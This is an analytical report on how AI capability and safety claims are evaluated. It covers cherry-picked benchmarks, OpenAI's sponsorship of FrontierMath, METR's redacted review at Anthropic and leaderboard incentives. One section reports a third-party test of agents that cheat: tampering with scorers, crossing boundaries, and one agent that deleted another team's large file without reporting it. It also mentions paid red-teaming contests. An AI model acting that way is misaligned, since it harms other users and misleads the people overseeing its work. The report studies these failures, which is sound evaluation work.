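| Commissioned benchmark | The evaluator, for a paying developer | The evaluator and often the developer | Either of them | Each can withhold its own results, and the contract may hide who paid |
| Review by permission | The evaluator, within the access it gets | The developer, which owns the data | The evaluator, largely on the developer's data | The developer, for confidential details |

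### Choosing the tests, the rivals and the questions

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it called the model the world's most intelligent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports three results near the top: 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

Independent rankings were less one-sided. Improvado, a marketing-data company, compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and found that the two tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. Fable came first on Arena's ranking of agents, though the margins of error overlapped, while Astra led on Epoch AI's index and the hardest mathematics tests. Astra also won on Terminal Bench 4.0, a coding test, but only by about 57.9% to 55.8%, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents. OpenAI's three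 headline scores may all be right, but they cover Astra's best subjects, and a buyer who wanted help with long documents would learn little from them.

Any strong developer can find tests on which its model looks good if there are enough to choose from. If two equally good models take 20 unrelated tests, each has a better than 99% chance of winning at least five, which is enough to fill a chart in a launch announcement.

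Developers also choose the baseline score that a new model is compared with. MindStudio reports that Astra took ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. In its chart, OpenAI set the resulting 99.9% beside the scores of older models that had run under less favourable conditions. MindStudio doesn't object to the adapter itself, since a product like ChatGPT may well preserve reasoning in normal use. But the chart doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the adapter. Running an older model with the same adapter would have separated the two.

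The achievement isn't in much doubt, because Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation confirms in OpenAI's post that Astra beat the foundation's baseline for human efficiency on 96% of levels. But the chart may exaggerate Astra's lead over earlier models.

Developers sometimes use their own previous product as the baseline. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Reporting the time along with the score is good practice. This comparison is what an existing customer needs to decide whether to upgrade, but someone choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic needs a comparison of the two companies' models.

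The third choice, which questions to count, is the easiest to miss. In its August 2025 launch post for GPT-5, OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI had used only the 477 problems it had validated on its own computers. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500.

A score of 74.9% on 477 problems means GPT-5 solved about 357. If it had failed the other 23, its score on the full set of 500 would have been about 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, 76%. It needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of Opus 4.1. At its usual success rate it would have solved about 17, so its lead depended on one or two problems that OpenAI hadn't tested. Readers could calculate this only because OpenAI disclosed that it used the smaller set, and a bar chart of the scores doesn't show it.

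### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

A developer that cites somebody else's benchmark looks less self-interested than one that writes its own. FrontierMath seemed a good example of an outside benchmark. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 as a collection of very hard mathematics problems, of which leading models solved less than 2%. The answers were unpublished, and news coverage presented the secrecy as a way to stop AI companies from training on them.

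OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December with a chart that put the model's score on FrontierMath at 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, The Decoder reported. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

The terms of OpenAI's involvement became public a month later, after a contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before the launch of o3.

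More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and according to The Decoder most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. The contract explains only part of this misunderstanding, because by Epoch AI's own account it did not prevent the organisation from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised.

Besiroglu's reassurance about the 50 reserved problems was also a little too strong. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he called them an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set". According to Epoch AI's clarification, OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. A company with skilled mathematicians could work out some of those solutions or train on similar problems.

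There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either. Besiroglu said the company had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the material. Access can help a developer even without training. The developer can use the problems to choose between several versions of a model or to find the settings that score best, which is best-of-N selection on a test that its rivals can't see. Epoch AI may not share the questions with other developers unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

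No outsider had confirmed the 25% score when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model," according to The Decoder.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI had just released. It scored about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several possible reasons for the gap, including better supporting software, more computing power and a different set of questions. OpenAI had probably used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch AI used 290 from a later one. If the larger set contained the smaller one, the change of questions can't be the whole explanation. A model that solved 25.2% of 180 problems solved about 45. Even if it failed every added problem, it would score 45/290, or about 16%, well above 10%.

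Computing power probably accounts for much of the rest. At the December launch, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the model exceeded 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the chart also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch AI later found. The released model was also different, as OpenAI confirmed when ARC Prize's scores fell in the same way. OpenAI and Epoch AI could therefore both have reported their scores honestly.

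The released o3's score of 10% on FrontierMath in April is mild evidence against the worst suspicion, that the model had memorised the solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems, so a model that had memorised them should have scored much higher.

Could the 50 reserved problems detect cheating in future? Only if it were blatant. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. The standard error of the difference between that result and its score on the other 50 is

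√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067

or about 6.7 percentage points. The model would have to score around 12% on the reserved problems before the gap became statistically significant. Memorising the solutions would show up clearly. A few points gained by tuning the settings wouldn't.

Since January 2025, Epoch AI has been free to test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, so OpenAI cannot veto them. Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the start. It needed to make this promise because OpenAI had already commissioned another set of even harder problems, which became Tier 4, the part of FrontierMath on which OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Readers of the Astra announcement should know that OpenAI commissioned the test on which it reported the record score.

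### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Only developers can see the evidence for some capability claims, such as claims about whether AI is speeding up AI development. That evidence includes the scores of unreleased models, the computing used to train them and how staff spend their time, none of which any leaderboard collects.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that tests how well models handle long tasks. The team did the work of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

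METR chose its methods and wrote its own conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down its requests for information. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models. METR worked from records and interviews, so any mistake in Anthropic's internal scores could have carried over into its analysis.

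Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The most measurable evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

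| Analysis of the index | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR judged that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 times would mean hardly any acceleration. The benchmark data alone therefore can't establish the conclusion, but METR had other evidence.

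Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's responsible scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them by saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had argued in October that some safety information could also help malicious actors, and that deep access for a few evaluators was the best substitute for publishing everything.

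METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it. Readers, it wrote, had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's argument deserves some weight, because if the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was studying. But a company would also want to hide the same pages for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

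In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a broader case for publication. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Secrecy therefore does more harm in AI evaluation than in accounting. An accountant can keep a client's books confidential and still be useful, because most other accountants would apply the same rules to them. Two AI evaluators might disagree about the same evidence, as METR's own team partly did.

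METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so they know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. Arena's readers lack this protection. When OpenAI redacted parts of METR's earlier report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato was able to say that the removed material, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, had not affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic report, the redacted material had mattered a great deal.

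### What METR's access changed

The access still produced information that Anthropic hadn't volunteered. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

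The public wording presented a close judgment as a clear one, which made the situation look less worrying, though it wasn't false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

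An earlier review, METR (2026), found a plainer error in Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample and its framing. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone.

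Staff opinions are an unreliable measure. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR estimated a twofold speedup in the improvement of the models themselves. The two figures measure different things, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait a week for computing power. But a company could easily quote the first figure in a press release as if it were the second.

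Anthropic allowed METR to publish all of these criticisms, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But such reviews depend on the developer's consent. Another developer could refuse access, and nobody would learn what a review would have found. An open letter by the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks every leading company to accept such reviews from more than one evaluator.

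### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Outside evaluators don't need developers' permission to test models that anyone can buy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

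A benchmark question usually has one right answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI's research tasks also required models to decide which findings mattered, and the models struggled with this. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two models that do equally well on benchmark questions can differ widely on research tasks like these.

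METR found possible evidence of something similar. The speed-up on the index fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, and that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models. The first explanation would predict a gap like the one Epoch AI found between Fable and Astra, but a single employer's tasks aren't enough to show whether that explanation is correct.

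The 17-point gap depends on Epoch AI's own standard for good work, and a law firm or a hospital might rank the two models in the opposite order. Hand grading also brings in the graders' tastes, which matters more when there are few tasks. It is harder to argue that Epoch AI favoured a funder, since OpenAI had paid it for hundreds of problems and OpenAI's model lost.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

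Developers' claims that their models behave well are even harder to judge than claims about capability, because most public safety data comes from the developers. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the model most in line with human values and supported this partly with a new test of its own. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing third-party results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write and run the tests, and they keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

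The most widely reported test measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

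InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors") gives the highest and lowest rates. The table's last column follows from each score being an average over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate | Fewest scenarios in which it could have cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1 |
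| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 16 |

With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Nearly all of the gap between Astra and Fable could therefore come from a single scenario, and a different set of scenarios might reverse their order. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to come from one or two odd scenarios. OpenAI's claim about its models held up reasonably well on this test, at least for a later version of Astra and for this kind of misbehaviour.

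Gray Swan sells AI security, so it gains when businesses worry about the models they use. It also needs good relations with the companies that build those models. Its public contests pay people to break the safeguards of leading developers' models, and the latest version offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the November round, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding.

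On 2 December, the tracker added a result for a version of the same model under the name Cygnet, one of Gray Swan's own products. Gray Swan was then both grading a weak model and offering a remedy for it. The same update recorded a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, which may mean that Meta helped create it. Neither fact makes the scores wrong, but because the questions are private, readers have to trust Gray Swan about how it wrote the scenarios and what it counted as cheating.

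The tracker has an independence policy. For comparison, Transluce, another outside evaluator and a nonprofit, gives actual figures in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. It had carried out no paid evaluations. The 32% might still worry a reader, but the disclosure lets them judge how serious the concern is.

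### Proofs that need no evaluator

Some results can be checked without trusting the developer or an evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), a Lean version followed a day after the proof.

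Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its user writes out the theorem, the definitions and every step of the argument, leaving nothing to intuition. A small central program then checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a short list of basic assumptions. Anyone with the files can run the check, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or their commercial interests.

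Best-of-N selection can't inflate this kind of result either. A developer that makes fifty attempts at a theorem and publishes the one that passes still has a correct proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the announcement says. If someone defines a term slightly wrongly, Lean may correctly verify a theorem that is much easier than the famous one, which is one reason to have experts look at a computer-checked proof. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies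 on.

That complaint concerns something Lean can't check. A valid proof establishes that the theorem is true, and if no one had proved it before, the proof is very strong evidence that the developer's system, with whatever help it had, could do something new. But the proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds. If a company tried 200 open problems and solved two, both proofs would be just as valid as if it had tried only those two, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for the model would want to know about the 198 failures. The proofs that OpenAI published after the 2025 Olympiad didn't show a success rate either.

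Most of what buyers want from AI doesn't come with a proof that it is correct. Software that must pass a set of tests comes fairly close, as does a faster algorithm that anyone can time. But someone has to judge a legal memo, a diagnosis or a claim that research is going twice as fast, and it matters who pays that person and what they are allowed to publish.

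## How developers, buyers and investors respond to rankings

A high rank can bring a developer customers, funding and press coverage, so developers have a reason to spend money on getting one. The next ranking then partly reflects that spending. For example, when Singh and colleagues trained a small model partly on Arena's data, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts roughly doubled.

Developers can raise a benchmark score without the test questions by training a model on similar questions, teaching it the expected answer format, or using feedback from a similar grader. Benchmark rules often don't forbid this, and outsiders have trouble detecting it. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) call it "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves. They consider it an expected response to the rewards for a higher score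 rather than cheating.

### A race with no stable end

Chen and colleagues model the situation as a game. An evaluator announces how it will test models, and each developer then decides how much to spend on training for the test. Every model has an underlying quality that the developers know and the evaluator doesn't. A developer's reward depends only on its rank.

They assume that a better model scores higher after the same amount of training, and that each extra bit of training helps less than the one before. They also assume that a weaker model's disadvantage doesn't shrink as the target score rises, and that luck doesn't affect the scores.

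Under these assumptions, the ranking is correct whenever developers reach an equilibrium, a state in which none of them could do better by changing only its own spending. At that equilibrium, nobody trains for the test at all. But it exists only if, for every model below first place,

cost of overtaking the next model up ≥ extra reward for moving up one place

Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. If B's developer can overtake A by spending $2 million, it will. A's developer can then retake the lead for very little, which makes B's $2 million a waste. If B's developer stops spending, A's developer can save money by stopping too, which again gives B's developer a reason to spend.

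In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that current benchmarks create games with no equilibrium. Their theorem supports this only where overtaking a competitor costs less than the higher rank earns, and they don't measure what a higher rank earns. Overtaking is probably cheap, though, wherever models have nearly equal scores, as they do near the top of Arena. The theorem also covers only fixed spending plans. If developers varied their spending unpredictably, they might reach an equilibrium in which the weaker model sometimes ranks first.

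### Training every model before testing it

Under the proposed remedy, called tune-before-test, the evaluator gives every model the same amount of training for the task before scoring it. Because extra training helps less and less, a developer that has already trained for the test loses most of its advantage and has little reason to train for it further.

Chen and colleagues tested this on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using size as a stand-in for underlying quality. The task was to work out what a pronoun refers to. Without tuning, one model needed 18 extra training steps to overtake the next one up. After the evaluator had tuned every model for 3,000 steps, any model would have needed at least 384,668 extra steps to do so.

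That last figure is much less certain than its six digits make it look. The researchers trained the models for at most 3,000 steps and extended the fitted curves more than a hundred times further. All five models also came from one family, so they had probably been trained similarly before the experiment, unlike competing developers' models.

A much smaller amount of tuning may be enough to remove the incentive to overtake. In a worked example, Chen and colleagues suppose that moving up one place is worth the cost of 1,000 training steps, and estimate that about four steps of tuning would do this. The estimate depends on the stronger model gaining about three times as much from tuning as the weaker one. If both gained equally, their formula would give about 73 steps, which is still a small amount.

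Access is a harder problem than cost. An evaluator can tune a model that anyone can download, but would need the developer's help to tune most closed ones. Tuning also changes what the score means, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can mix a model's general ability with its ability to adapt during the evaluation. A customer who plans to use the model as sold may care only about its score without tuning.

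### Whether competition makes models alike

If every developer trains for the same ranking, their models might become more similar. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines when this would happen. In the paper's model, each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics, to raise its average win rate against rivals. The evaluator decides how much each skill counts.

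Developers that turn money into skills in similar ways end up with similar models, while those with different advantages may specialise. In one example, two skills count equally, and each developer is four times as good at improving one of them as the other. Each invests in its stronger skill until another dollar there would only just pay for itself. The first dollar spent on the weaker skill would return only 50 cents, so neither developer invests in it.

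Developers with different methods can still build similar models. In another example, one skill counts for 65% of the result, and two developers with very different methods both concentrate on it.

Developers in this model can settle on stable plans more easily than those in Chen and colleagues' model because they care about win rates instead of ranks. Passing a rival by one point barely changes a developer's win rate, but it can change which developer ranks first and gets the press coverage. Which model fits better depends on whether customers, investors and journalists respond to the size of a lead or only to who is ahead.

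Raman and colleagues also studied Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026, along with usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many developers' models.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Arena's first and 10th models | July 2024 to September 2026 | 53% smaller |
| Gap between first and 20th | July 2024 to September 2026 | 61% smaller |
| Gap between first and 50th | July 2024 to September 2026 | 66% smaller |
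| Developers within 100 points of the leader | July 2024 to September 2026 | 2.4 times as many |
| Effective number of developers used on OpenRouter | January 2025 to August 2026 | 2.7 times as many |

The effective number in the last row is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with 25% each count as four. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as about 1.9.

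The top of Arena has become more crowded, but this may overstate how much the models' abilities have converged. As more models enter a ranking, the tenth model's score tends to be closer to the first's even if no developer catches up. The number of developers near the top has also risen, which suggests that extra entries from the same companies don't fully explain the crowding. But if visitors can't tell two strong answers apart, they will split their votes about evenly even when one model is more often correct.

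To look for lasting strengths, Raman and colleagues compared the scores of each developer's best model in eight categories, after adjusting for the developer's overall level and each category's average. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above the expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere was always above it in creative writing, for example, and Anthropic was always below it in the English category. If scores had fallen above or below at random each quarter, fewer than one combination would have been this consistent on average. The quarters aren't fully independent, because a developer's best model can stay the same for months, but chance is still unlikely to explain all 29.

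The researchers also found little sign of a profile shared by all developers. This is limited evidence against one, because subtracting each category's average removes any change that all developers make together. If every company shifted its effort from creative writing to coding, this comparison wouldn't reveal it. The remaining differences between developers grew at first and later shrank, so their models have recently become less specialised, though some strengths have lasted.

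Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For each additional ten points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 points more there, with a 95% range of roughly 2.5 to 7.1. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since an unluckily low score widens the gap and the next model will probably score higher anyway. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone didn't explain the pattern.

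They caution that their data don't show that rankings caused any of these changes. A developer with a weak coding model would hear about it from customers even if Arena didn't exist.

### A simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the AI market, because nobody can rerun the real one with different rules for evaluators. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In one version, language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. In another, everyone follows fixed rules. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

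Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and carrying out tasks as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus some noise. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted average, but its weights reflect what customers need. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues calculate

gap = published score − satisfaction of the matching customers

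where customers count for more if their group is large or if their needs resemble what the benchmark measures. A positive gap means that customers get less than the score suggests.

The main experiment compared public tests with secret ones. When language models made the decisions, secrecy brought the gap closer to zero on 10 of 13 benchmarks and moved it further from zero on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

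The clinical benchmark shows how secrecy can backfire. Scores on it depend mainly on medical knowledge, but the simulated developers had invested more in reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it. The secret version gave reasoning more weight. Suppose a model scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. If knowledge counts for 65% and reasoning for 35%, its overall score is 60.5. If they count equally, its score rises to 65, even though the model is no better at medicine and its users are no happier.

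This result depends heavily on how Dave and colleagues represented secrecy. Their secret tests weight the six abilities differently from the public tests, as a rough stand-in for problems such as memorised answers. When both kinds of test had the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the version with fixed rules, the different weights alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, and developers' abilities hardly changed on most benchmarks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a secret test measures something slightly different than of whether secrecy discourages developers from training for the test.

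The results also depend on the choice of customers and benchmarks. When the researchers counted only customers who cared strongly about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening. When the simulation began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the fixed-rule version.

A smaller experiment tested best-of-N selection by making the evaluator a company that sold extra submissions. Developers could pay to submit up to ten times per round, and those who did also got early information about new benchmarks. In two runs with language models, the average gap between score and satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

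The direction is what we would expect from best-of-N selection, but the experiment changed several things at once, including developers' budgets and access to information, so it can't isolate the effect of extra submissions. The combined effect of these changes on competition was even less clear. The market became slightly less concentrated in the two runs with language models and slightly more concentrated on average in 30 runs with fixed rules, and neither result is strong enough to rely on.

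Dave and colleagues write that the simulation "predicts no real market", so its results are hypotheses rather than measurements. The most useful hypothesis is that a secret test can make scores more misleading if it rewards abilities that developers already have but the test's users don't need. An evaluator with both public and secret questions could check this by comparing how closely scores on each set match customers' experience.

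### How researchers and buyers use scores

The interviews in *The Trust Paradox* give some idea of how users treat rankings. The eight participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science. Seven knew that developers could game fixed benchmarks, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. One said such recommendations accounted for "90% of my usage".

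Only three of the eight interviewees described using rankings to narrow their choices, and five had known little or nothing about these leaderboards beforehand. The interviews therefore only partly support the paradox the paper describes, in which all eight distrusted rankings but kept using them this way. All eight preferred rankings based on people's votes to fixed benchmarks, but the researchers had just shown them a comparison of the two, so some were giving a first impression.

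Rankings can still influence people who never look at them, because a colleague's recommendation may be based on a leaderboard. All three participants who worked on language processing also said that paper reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models, so researchers may have to use a highly ranked model even if they don't trust the ranking. Participants in other fields didn't report this pressure.

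Seven of the eight participants, all academics, wanted leaderboards to show prices, and five said cost affected which model they chose. Companies buying AI may care even more about prices, but this sample doesn't show how companies choose. Purchasing records or a survey of buyers would be better evidence.

OpenRouter's data show which models people use, but not why. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the usage that Raman and colleagues could match to Arena scores. This is limited support for the ranking because the band is wide. A model 150 points behind loses to the leader about 70% of the time, so many users are evidently content with a model well below first place. Lower prices or different strengths could explain that. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, and software chooses the model for some of its users.

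Buyers who choose the top-ranked model can expect it to perform slightly worse than its score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the winner's curse, which also raises scores in best-of-N selection, to the whole leaderboard. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".) Suppose ten models would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and an evaluator tests each on 400 questions. The highest score will be about 83% on average. With 1,600 questions it would be about 81.5%, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the excess.

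Because all ten models in this example are equally good, the buyer loses only by paying more for the apparent winner or by switching away from a model that worked just as well. The paper's correction method, RULER, adjusts each score for its position in the ranking and groups models when the data don't show which is better. A buyer who saw all ten models in one group would know to choose on price.

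Even a corrected score may be a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. In *Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) argues that very few launch charts show buyers whether a model will be better at their work. He separates coding, which can largely be checked automatically, from most other office work, which can't. Buyers of coding assistants can therefore discover fairly quickly from their own tests that a ranking misled them, while a company that uses AI for strategy documents may never find out that it chose badly.

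### Investors, headlines and bets

Investors' reactions help determine whether overtaking a rival is worth the cost. Chan's *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, is about the link between benchmarks and funding. For a Harvard course, Zheng, Chung and colleagues studied how stock markets reacted to new models. But a developer may announce a new product, its price and its test scores on the same day, so a rise in its share price can't show how much investors cared about the ranking.

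Near-ties offer a better test because luck largely decides which of two almost equally good models ranks first. Researchers could compare usage, funding and share prices after many near-ties. If the winners consistently gained more than the runners-up, the difference would be a fair estimate of what first place itself is worth, which is the missing quantity in Chen and colleagues' theorem. The study would have to exclude cases where a developer could have changed the result, for example by entering several variants.

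Journalists probably make first place more valuable. Coverage of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 emphasized first place and often left out the margins of error. If readers see only who came first, a lead of one point can bring as much attention as a lead of 30, and developers have more reason to compete over very small differences.

People can win or lose money on the same small differences through prediction markets. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, has offered contracts on which company will have the top model on Arena at the end of a month. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company is first and trades at 60 cents. Bettors are then putting the chance that the company will top Arena's ranking at roughly 60%. A journalist who quotes the price as the chance that the company has the best model has misread it.

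Betting on rankings rewards people for working out what developers are about to release, so prices may contain information that isn't yet in the ranking. It also gives people with no connection to a developer a reason to cast dishonest votes. The temptation is greatest when the top two models are nearly tied, because fewer votes are needed to change the payout.

### Whether rankings speed up progress

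Optimists think competition for rank mostly produces better technology. Hellum, Jensen and colleagues support this view with an economic model in which researchers work on a common task with shared data, a measure of success fixed in advance and a leaderboard. This makes research cheaper and results easier to compare. In the model, researchers put in more effort, innovate more and misrepresent their results less. The economists cite successes in computer science and propose a similar competition for explaining the prices of financial assets.

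Image recognition is a good example of such a success. Developers competing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, used the same training data. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that ImageNet rankings carried over well to other sets of images, so a system that rose in the ranking had usually become better at recognising pictures in general.

Today's language-model rankings often lack shared training data. Developers choose their own and usually keep it secret, so a higher score could come from a better method, more money or closer preparation for the test. Hellum and colleagues' argument applies less well here, because part of the benefit they describe comes from making results comparable. Tune-before-test would restore some of that comparability. Hardt helped propose it as a way to fix developers' incentives. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking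 To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired.

The catching-up that Raman and colleagues found could mean that developers are fixing their weaknesses, as optimists would predict, or only that they have learned to please Arena's voters in those categories. Researchers could test this by checking whether a developer that gains 20 points in Arena's coding category also improves on programming tasks unconnected to Arena.

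Rankings probably speed up work on whatever they measure, and in coding much of that work is useful, because a program that passes good tests is worth having. The work is less likely to be useful where voters or graders can't tell whether an answer is right, because a developer can rise in the rankings just as quickly by making its model sound more convincing.

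## Rules for evaluators and the evidence that they work

Nobody appears to have tested a rule for AI evaluators by applying it to some and not others. The best evidence comes from finance, pollution control and medicine, where companies also need favorable reports from outsiders and can influence who writes them. Some of that evidence is strong, but AI differs from those fields in ways that weaken the comparison.

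### Paying and choosing the rater

Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency such as Moody's to rate how likely they are to repay investors. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, an agency that gives low ratings may lose customers.

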